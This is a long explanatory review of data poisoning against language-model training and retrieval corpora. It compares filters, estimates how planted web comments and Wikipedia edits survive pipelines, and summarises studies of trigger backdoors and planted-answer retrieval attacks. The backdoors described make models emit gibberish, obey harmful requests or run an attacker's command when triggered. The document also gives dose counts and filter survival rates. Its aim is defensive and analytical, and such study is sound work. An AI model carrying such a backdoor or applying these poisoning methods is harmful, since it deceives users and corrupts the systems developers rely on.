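# Data poisoning of training and retrieval corpora: keyword filters and statistical anomaly filters compared

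## Poisoned documents and the filters meant to remove them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the documents it uses. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from web pages that anyone can create or edit. Many systems also search a second collection when a user asks a question, and the model reads the results before answering. An attacker who gets the right documents into either collection can change what the model says without breaking into any computer.

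Developers try to stop data poisoning with filters, which are programs that remove suspicious documents from a collection. Keyword filters look for words, patterns or web addresses from a prewritten list. Statistical anomaly filters measure each document and remove those whose measurements are far from normal. Each type misses some poisoned documents that the other catches, and some get past both.

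### The training corpus and the retrieval corpus

The training corpus is the set of documents a model learns from. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in general text. Fine-tuning then uses far fewer documents, typically questions paired with the kind of answer the developers want. Strangers contribute to both stages. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), notes that developers scrape pretraining text from a wide range of public sources and may also gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of people.

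*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, describes in unusual detail how such a corpus is assembled. The developers extracted the plain text of 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then used rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut the number to 9.7 billion. A classifier graded the rest for quality, and the developers mixed the higher-graded documents with academic papers, computer code and some smaller sources. The final mix had 5.9 trillion tokens from about 3.9 billion documents, which one person would need more than 120 years to look through at one second per document.

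These steps exist mainly to remove junk, and any protection they give against an attacker is largely a side effect. After training, the model no longer uses the documents, but what it learned from them stays in its weights. Deleting a bad page from the corpus at that point doesn't change the model, and repairing it may require retraining from scratch.

A retrieval corpus works differently. It is the collection a system searches when a question arrives, and answering with the help of what the search brings back goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the steps. A program called an encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. When a question comes in, an encoder does the same to the question. The system then gives every document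 a similarity score,

$$S(Q, T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $T$ the document, $f_Q$ and $f_T$ the encoders for each, and $\mathrm{Sim}$ a standard measure of how close two lists of numbers are. It takes the $k$ documents with the highest scores and places them in front of the model along with the question. One of the collections that Zou and colleagues used for testing held 2,681,468 texts, of which the model sees only those few.

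*RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for damaged retrieval corpora, describes the model's answer as an implicit arbitration between the retrieved documents and what the model learned in training. A planted document therefore has to reach the top $k$ and then influence the answer. If it does, it takes effect immediately, without any retraining, and loses its effect as soon as someone deletes it.

### Poisoned documents, backdoors and triggers

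A poisoned document is one that an attacker has placed or altered to change what a model says or does. An honest page with a mistake may mislead a model in the same way, but it is not poisoned, because the definition depends on the attacker's purpose. It is hard to build a filter that separates the two, since a document's text rarely shows why its author wrote it.

Poisoned documents can shift a model's answers across the board or install a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that wrote normally until the prompt contained a particular phrase, then produced gibberish. In another of their experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Testers who don't know the trigger can miss a backdoor because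 the model behaves normally without it. Triggers can also look ordinary. A survey, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the forms they have taken in text.

Researchers measure how well an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of test questions on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Papers count different outcomes as success, so the same rate in two papers can describe quite different amounts of damage. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues counted how many prompts containing the trigger made the model change language. Zou and colleagues counted the target questions to which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. A backdoor also has to stay hidden, so Souly and colleagues also reported how often the model behaved normally with no trigger and how often it did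 so with a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

### Three kinds of poison

Odd-string poison contains text that ordinary writing does not, such as a rare token, gibberish or a string that a machine has optimised for some effect. For example, a poisoned page might begin like an encyclopaedia article, break off at an invented code word, and continue in random fragments of words. A model that trains on enough of these pages learns that nonsense follows the code word. For retrieval corpora, Zou and colleagues describe earlier work in which systems fetched meaningless strings in response to many kinds of questions, although those strings could not steer the model to an answer the attacker chose.

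False-claim poison is ordinary, fluent prose that asserts something false or slanted. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain created a harmless example in 2026, which he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a nonexistent South Dakota contest, and gave himself first prize. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo reported that both later stopped, after the stunt had drawn wide publicity.

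The same kind of poison can go into a training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained small models on web text with small amounts of material favouring one company over a rival (Citroën and Renault were one pair) on grounds such as reliability or cost. The models then assigned higher probability to statements favouring that company. Such text need not look odd. One test in *RAGStress* replaces the correct answer in a document with a plausible wrong one but keeps the structure and authoritative tone, so a filter has very little to measure.

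Hidden-trait poison consists of training examples that look ordinary individually but together teach a preference or behaviour that is not stated in any of them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration. Researchers tell one model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

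How worrying this is depends on the version. Nief and colleagues found that the number-sequence effect appeared when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but vanished when they trained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the standing instructions at the start of the conversation differed from those in training. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a more robust effect. Models trained on short, sensible answers to everyday requests became more positive about a target such as the United Kingdom, even when a different family of model had written the answers. Such data is much closer to what a developer might use, though in the main experiments every example was poisoned.

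Hidden-trait poison works only in training, because the trait gets into a model through changes to its weights. When Nief and colleagues switched off the trained add-on at a few key words in the prompt, most of the model's preference for an animal disappeared. A retrieval corpus doesn't change the weights, so a document there can affect the model only through what the model reads in it, and a list of numbers contains nothing about the animal. Odd-string and false-claim poison work in both places, and one document can be both, such as a fluent false article that contains a rare trigger word.

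### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every filter computes a score for each document and removes the documents whose score lies beyond a threshold. In the language filter that Graf and colleagues describe, for example, a classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the filter keeps the page only if that probability is above 0.65. For poisoned documents, it is easier to think of the score as a measure of suspicion, so that the filter removes documents that score above the threshold.

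A keyword filter also scores each document, by counting its matches with a list. The strictest version removes a document for a single match, while softer versions allow some matches. For academic PDFs, Olmo 3's developers dropped any document in which spam and search-engine bait made up more than 0.4% of the words.

A filter's true-positive rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. If 10 of 1,000 documents are poisoned, a filter that flags 8 of the poisoned documents and 99 of the 990 clean ones has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. If the developers raise the score threshold for flagging, the filter might flag 6 poisoned documents and 33 clean ones, lowering the rates to 60% and 3.3%. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Improving both rates at once requires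 a score that better separates poisoned documents from clean ones.

A developer seldom has samples of the poison an attacker will use, so the true-positive rate is unknown when the developer chooses a filter's threshold. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate because clean documents are plentiful. Draganov and colleagues used it to set the threshold for one of their filters, which scored examples by how unusual their word frequencies were. They chose the threshold at which the filter flagged 5% of a separate, clean dataset. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 clean documents above. Setting the threshold this way does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of the poison.

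### Known to be bad, or unlike the reference data

A keyword filter checks whether a document contains anything on a list of known bad items. Such lists are routine in corpus building. The pipeline in *AICC* (2025), a paper on a 7.3-trillion-token web corpus, includes blacklists of addresses and keywords. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a paper on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports blocking web domains known to be malicious.

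An anomaly filter checks whether a new document is unlike the reference data, a set of documents that the developer takes to be clean, so it doesn't need a list of what to remove. It might compare documents by word frequency, distance between embeddings, or perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The results depend on the choice of reference data. If that data already contains poisoned documents, the filter will treat similar ones as normal.

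The same division has long existed in computer security. IEEE's *Network Intrusion Detection* contrasts signature detection, which is fast and reliable against known attacks but misses new ones, with anomaly detection, which can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms. The comparison applies only in part to documents, because anomaly detection on a network assumes that an intruder behaves measurably differently from an authorised user, while an attacker who plants documents can write exactly what an honest person might have written.

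Neither kind of filter measures whether a document is true or harmful, so both can miss a document like Germain's hot dog article. No sensible blocklist would have contained its vocabulary, and an anomaly filter would probably have missed it because many web pages rank people at something. A blocklist could have stopped the article by naming Germain's website, but only after someone had identified the site as unreliable. Filters can also remove sound documents, such as a poem in dialect or a table of chemical names, because they may differ greatly from the reference data. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns that high false-positive rates can remove legitimate but unusual examples and leave the training data poorer and less diverse.

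### One document or the whole collection

The filters described so far are applied to each document separately. A dataset-level test checks whether a whole collection differs from reference data. Suppose a company buys 50,000 fine-tuning examples from a contractor. It can count how often each word occurs in them, do the same for examples it trusts, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. A positive result does not identify the bad examples, and the cause may be innocent, such as a different mix of topics. The company can still refuse the batch or ask where it came from. Researchers use the term "dataset-level" loosely. Draganov and colleagues apply it to their filters because they examine many samples, but those filters still keep or drop each sample individually.

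Whether a dataset-level test can detect poison depends largely on how much of the data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues put a backdoor into a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, far too little to noticeably change an average over the whole corpus. Hidden-trait poison may be easier for such a test to detect, because its effect depended on the poisoned share of the data in experiments by Draganov and colleagues. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

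## How poisoned documents enter training data

To get a document into someone else's training corpus, an attacker has to put it on a page that the developer's crawler or dataset covers, have it there when a program copies the page, and get it past the filters. Researchers have mostly studied these steps in simulation because planting real poisoned documents on the web could damage other people's models.

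### Lapsed addresses and well-timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses that let an outsider get chosen content into well-known datasets for very little money.

Publishers of image datasets often released only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the images, sometimes years later. Some of the domain names had lapsed by then, and whoever registered a lapsed name could decide what later users received. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded these old datasets, they bought some of the lapsed domains and counted requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They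 also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried this, and found none.

The second weakness concerned Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but dataset builders use copies that Wikipedia publishes on a schedule, and a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. From how quickly editors had undone past edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles and, depending on the language, 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below these figures. However, English Wikipedia has roughly seven million articles, so even a thousandth of that 6.5% would be over 400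 articles.

Dataset publishers have since closed part of the first gap. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, short codes that no longer match if a file changes, and the most popular download tool can check them. The check also rejects a lot of good data, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors' corrections went in. They estimated that a one-day wait would remove about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

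A hash shows only that a page has not changed since someone listed it, so it does not protect against a page that was already poisoned when it was listed. Hashes also matter less for corpora like Olmo 3's, which begin with Common Crawl, because Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page and a later change of owner does not affect that copy. To poison such a corpus, an attacker has to get text onto pages before the crawler visits.

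### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites publish whatever visitors type into a comment box. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a poisoned comment would end up in a training corpus, using a method they call HalfLife. For a given route and a given data pipeline, it multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

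A page is injectable if the attacker can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after a program converts the page's code to plain text, and it is not filtered if the page then passes the developer's cleaning rules. The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability applies only to pages that made it through the earlier steps.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor that Olmo 3's developers had used. The extractor kept the poisoned comment in 71.9% of cases. They then applied Olmo 3's filters in order. Rules on features such as length, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality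 classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters passed 5.5% of the pages.

Starting from 100,000 pages, about 3,400 would have comments and 2,445 would keep the poisoned comment after extraction. Some 704 of those would pass the first set of rules, 284 the language filters, and 134 the quality classifier. The overall probability is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

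or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

This figure applies to a page picked at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. For a page that does have them, the chance is the product of the last two terms, or about 4%. However, 3.4% is too high an estimate of the share of pages open to an attacker. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, under a quarter, accepted comments from people without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the overall figure to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would cut it further, but the researchers did not measure their effect because they posted comments only on their own test sites, with default settings.

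Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's documents, which is 0.067%. That comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments. An attacker who wanted only a few hundred poisoned pages could post far fewer comments, though the filters would still multiply the number needed.

The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, but they would have removed most of them without the poisoned comments too. Filtering left 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Having a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. Both results make sense if a 37-word comment has little influence on a page's score compared with the rest of the page.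 The researchers suggest that developers could remove comments before filtering or treat them separately from the main text.

They also warn that smaller languages may be more exposed, because an attacker has less text to compete with. Carlini and colleagues similarly found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedias they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

### Routes that fail and poison that disappears

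Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of websites. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, while advertising networks fill their slots only when a visitor's browser runs that code. Of more than a million ad slots in the stored pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but typically inside frames that the text extractor could not read. Only 5.6% of the slots had any readable text. The researchers checked this text manually and found only topic links generated by Google and stray pieces of code, with nothing from advertisers.

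Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove poison that has passed the filters. Graf and colleagues tested this on four types of poison, with roughly 250 to 310 documents of each, by asking GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and text that repeated earlier instructions word for word survived in 1.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

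Rewriting therefore removes nearly all of this odd-string poison but leaves about two thirds of the false-claim poison. In the fourth sort, harmful answers with a trigger attached, the harmful content survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, which would leave a model with some bad examples but usually no backdoor. Rewriting used neither a list of suspicious strings nor a score for each document. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often, since there is less reason to drop it when paraphrasing well.

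### What the planted claims did to models

A poisoned document is of little use to an attacker if the model learns nothing from it. Graf and colleagues tested this in their experiment on company preferences, using models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (individual weights). The experiment favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an unseen statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

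The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, at the lowest and highest doses. The fine-tuning data contained no poison.

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% of tokens poisoned | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poisoned | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poisoned | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
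| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, one poisoned token in 100,000 moved the largest model by 11 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The test used 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so I would not read much into the remaining two or three points.

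The table also shows the most conspicuous version of the poison, which Graf and colleagues formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Plain text without speaker labels worked about as well before fine-tuning (+18.2 points in the largest model at the highest dose) but had no effect afterwards (−0.3).

Each poisoned corpus also used only 40 short texts, repeated until they reached the intended dose. A real campaign would probably need more variety to avoid looking like spam, and the experiment does not show whether varied claims would work better or worse.

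### Fine-tuning data from contractors and crowds

Researchers disagree about how exposed fine-tuning data is. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the data for the later stages of training as usually private and safe. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning the web, and they give no estimate comparable to the 0.13% for comments.

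An infiltrator would have advantages over someone posting comments. The examples go to the developer without needing a crawler to find them, and the infiltrator writes both the question and the answer. The collection is also much smaller, so one person's work makes up more of it. Having many contributors reduces each person's share but makes it easier for an attacker to join, perhaps under several names.

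Some developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, and Souly and colleagues list earlier attacks on such data. In another experiment they cite, 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a model treat chosen phrases as negative.

### Volunteer campaigns

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began openly trying to poison training data as a protest. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to faulty computer code. The people behind it write on their website that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species and that they intend to damage it. An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that they work for major US AI companies. Landymore noted that nobody yet knew how many websites would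 take part, or whether companies could easily filter out the code.

According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research on how practical poisoning is, even with small amounts of data. That research supports the project less than it may seem to, because the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues taught a model only one response to one trigger. Faulty programs with no common trigger would have to compete with all the working code in the corpus, so it would probably take far more of them to make a model worse at programming.

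The Reddit forum r/poison also dates from January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success was a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. After members posted it, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary for a time repeated the claim to people who asked whether the president was dead. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the content was clearly satire.

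The DuckDuckGo episode is evidence about search. The summary repeated a recent post and later stopped, so the system most likely retrieved the post when the user asked, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone retrained a model on it. Accounts of poisoning often fail to distinguish retrieval from training. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presented Germain's hot dog article as a case of poisoned training data, but the chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, much too soon for training to be a likely explanation.

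In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement that hopes to make future models less useful. Neither Landymore nor AdNews reports a measured effect on a trained model. Outsiders would also find such an effect hard to confirm, since they would need to know which pages a company had trained on.

### How many documents it takes

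Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training corpus, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and trained every combination three times, in case one run was a fluke.

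The researchers tested whether a model had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger by having it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

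The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but this did not protect them. For those models, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, while 0.1% of the corpus would have been 260 million. The older assumption therefore overstated the poison needed for this attack by a factor of about 600. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

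They checked the result with the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. This time they started from a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the proportion of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the proportion. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective, but an attacker on the open web has little control over how examples are grouped.

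The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available chat model, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to put the German backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack success rate to pass 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

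The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the training settings. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, changing how strongly the model adjusted to each example raised the number needed from 20 to 90. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant a hidden tool call (an unwanted action by a model that operates software) in a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, although the share appears to decide the outcome for hidden-trait poison.

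If 100 contractors each write an equal share of 50,000 fine-tuning examples, one dishonest contractor supplies 500. Those 500 examples would have been more than enough for the German backdoor but too few for the hidden tool call.

### Whether a backdoor lasts

A model usually goes through more training after it is trained on poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that this can weaken a backdoor. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the success rate of the German backdoor fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern from the three mixtures they tried. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, later training on 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

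Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on German questions with English answers, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success. The same treatment nearly eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The result is encouraging but somewhat artificial, because the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German. A developer who does not know what a backdoor does cannot easily write examples that train against it.

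Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2025) that the evidence that training on clean data can remove poison was preliminary. He advised companies to check the sources of their data, filter more aggressively and test models more thoroughly after training.

### What a gibberish backdoor leaves open

The figure of 250 documents, often cited to show how easy poisoning is, supports less than people often take from it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. Gibberish is also simple to learn, since the model only has to stop writing sensibly. The researchers said that more complex behaviour might need more data, and that they had not shown that their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

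They also placed the documents directly into the corpus, bypassing any step that might have removed them. Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 with their own survival rate to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to target. However, the figure of 250 comes from gibberish documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while the survival rate comes from fluent comments averaging 37.5 words. Each comment has perhaps a thirtieth as much text, and the filters might remove long gibberish documents more often than they removed the comments.

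Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with three stages of clean training. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the backdoor survived all three stages. With ordinary-looking text as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and in 50.9% of individual attempts. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command.

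With 250 documents, the same attack had no effect at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller tests only once, and the results are erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates after all training were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models, which were also trained on different amounts of clean text. These results don't show a fixed number of documents at which the attack works, though repeated runs might reveal one.

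The company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded after fine-tuning, most of all in the larger models, whereas the agent backdoor persisted and was strongest in the largest model. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning examples never contain the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the behavior it sets off. But the models, doses of poison and later training also differed, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison in the same pipeline to separate these explanations.

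## How poisoned documents enter a retrieval corpus and reach the answer

Zou and colleagues describe several ways an attacker could add a document to a retrieval corpus. If the corpus draws on Wikipedia, the attacker can edit an article. If the system collects web pages, the attacker can publish false news or run a website. An employee can add a file to a company's private collection.

Most experiments put the poisoned documents straight into a copy of the corpus, so their success rates apply only to documents that have already got in. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) did ask reviewers which documents would survive a simplified check. They thought 78% of the fluent poisoned passages would, compared with 12% of passages from an older attack that used machine-optimised strings. These figures are only the reviewers' opinions, since nobody tried to plant the passages anywhere.

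### The retrieval and generation conditions

For an attack to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted document from the corpus for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer with the document in its context. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Later work on defences, such as *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), uses both conditions.

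A system that fetches $k$ documents will include a single planted document $P$ for the question $Q$ if

$$S(Q, P) > s_k,$$

where $S$ is the similarity score and $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th best document already in the corpus. Suppose someone asks when a certain ferry stopped running, and the system fetches five documents. The true answer is 1998, and the attacker plants a passage that gives 2003.

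| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81, gives 1998 | 0.81, gives 1998 |
| 2 | 0.78, no date | 0.78, no date |
| 3 | 0.74, gives 1998 | **0.76, planted, gives 2003** |
| 4 | 0.71, no date | 0.74, gives 1998 |
| 5 | 0.69, gives 1998 | 0.71, no date |
| 6 (not fetched) | 0.66, no date | 0.69, gives 1998 |

The planted passage only had to score above 0.69 to replace a document with the right answer. The model now reads two documents that give 1998, down from three, and one that gives 2003. Five planted passages that all scored above 0.81 would have replaced all the other documents.

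Ten million extra pages about other subjects would make no difference here, because they would all score far below 0.69. A large corpus therefore gives less protection than its size suggests. When Qian enlarged a corpus from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the planted passage still reached the top ten for 74.2% of target questions, down from 86.4%. Presumably some of the added passages were close enough in subject to outrank it.

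Zou and colleagues define the generation condition as

$$\mathrm{LLM}(Q, \{P\}) = R,$$

which means that the model gives the attacker's answer $R$ when $P$ is the only document it reads. This is easier than what the ferry passage has to do, since two other documents contradict it. What the model already knows can also get in the way. Qian found that models sometimes ignored a planted passage about a well-established constant, such as the speed of light, and this accounted for roughly 18% of the failures at this stage.

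### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues tested the two conditions together in PoisonedRAG, a point of comparison for most later attacks. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections: Natural Questions (2,681,468 Wikipedia texts), HotpotQA (5,233,329 Wikipedia texts) and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 web texts). They used GPT-4 to pick a wrong answer to each question and write five short passages supporting it. In the main version of the attack, the attacker could not see the corpus, the retrieval program or the answering model.

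The system fetched five texts for each question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across eight models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Without the attack, PaLM 2 answered between 70% and 83% of the questions correctly.

The set-up favoured the attacker, because the number of planted passages matched the number of texts the system fetched. Planted passages made up 96%, 100% and 89% of the fetched texts for the three collections, so the model often read only planted text. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five fetched texts were planted. On Natural Questions, the attack's success rate was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. On HotpotQA, the rate fell to 41% when the system fetched 50 texts per question, at most five of them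 planted.

A single planted passage among four genuine ones thus determined the answer about half the time. One reason may be that the genuine texts often don't answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the five texts that an unpoisoned system retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three of the texts supported the correct answer.

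PoisonedRAG had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. In a test with 1,000 such questions, the system fetched a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors average accuracy would therefore see nothing unusual. The attack also worked on reworded versions of the target questions, succeeding 79% to 93% of the time when GPT-4 did the rewording.

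This precision means the attacker needs new passages for every question. Five passages in a retrieval corpus change the answer to one question and its close variants, whereas in the experiments on training data, 250 documents installed a backdoor that its trigger activated in any text.

### One passage per question

Zhang and colleagues argue that planting five passages for every question takes too much effort and is easy to notice. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants one passage, which also casts doubt on the documents that give the correct answer. They tested it on the same three collections with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and it succeeded 84% to 98% of the time. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one passage, succeeded 48% to 83% of the time. These figures show that PoisonedRAG is weaker when its passages are outnumbered by those with the correct answer but can still succeed,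 although Zhang and colleagues describe it as effective only when its passages are the majority.

Qian also used one passage per question but reported lower rates than Zou and colleagues. On 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with a corpus of 361,000 passages, the planted passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions and the model endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. Part of the gap comes from how success was counted. Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the attacker's words, even if it mentioned the false claim only to reject it. Qian had GPT-4 judge whether the reply endorsed the claim. Under the looser count, Qian's 57.5% would have been 68.9%.

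Most of these experiments used models that are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), attacks that planted ten documents per question had average success rates of 61.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5, even with defences in place. Both are small models, and the questions came from HotpotQA, an old collection whose answers they may well have learned in training.

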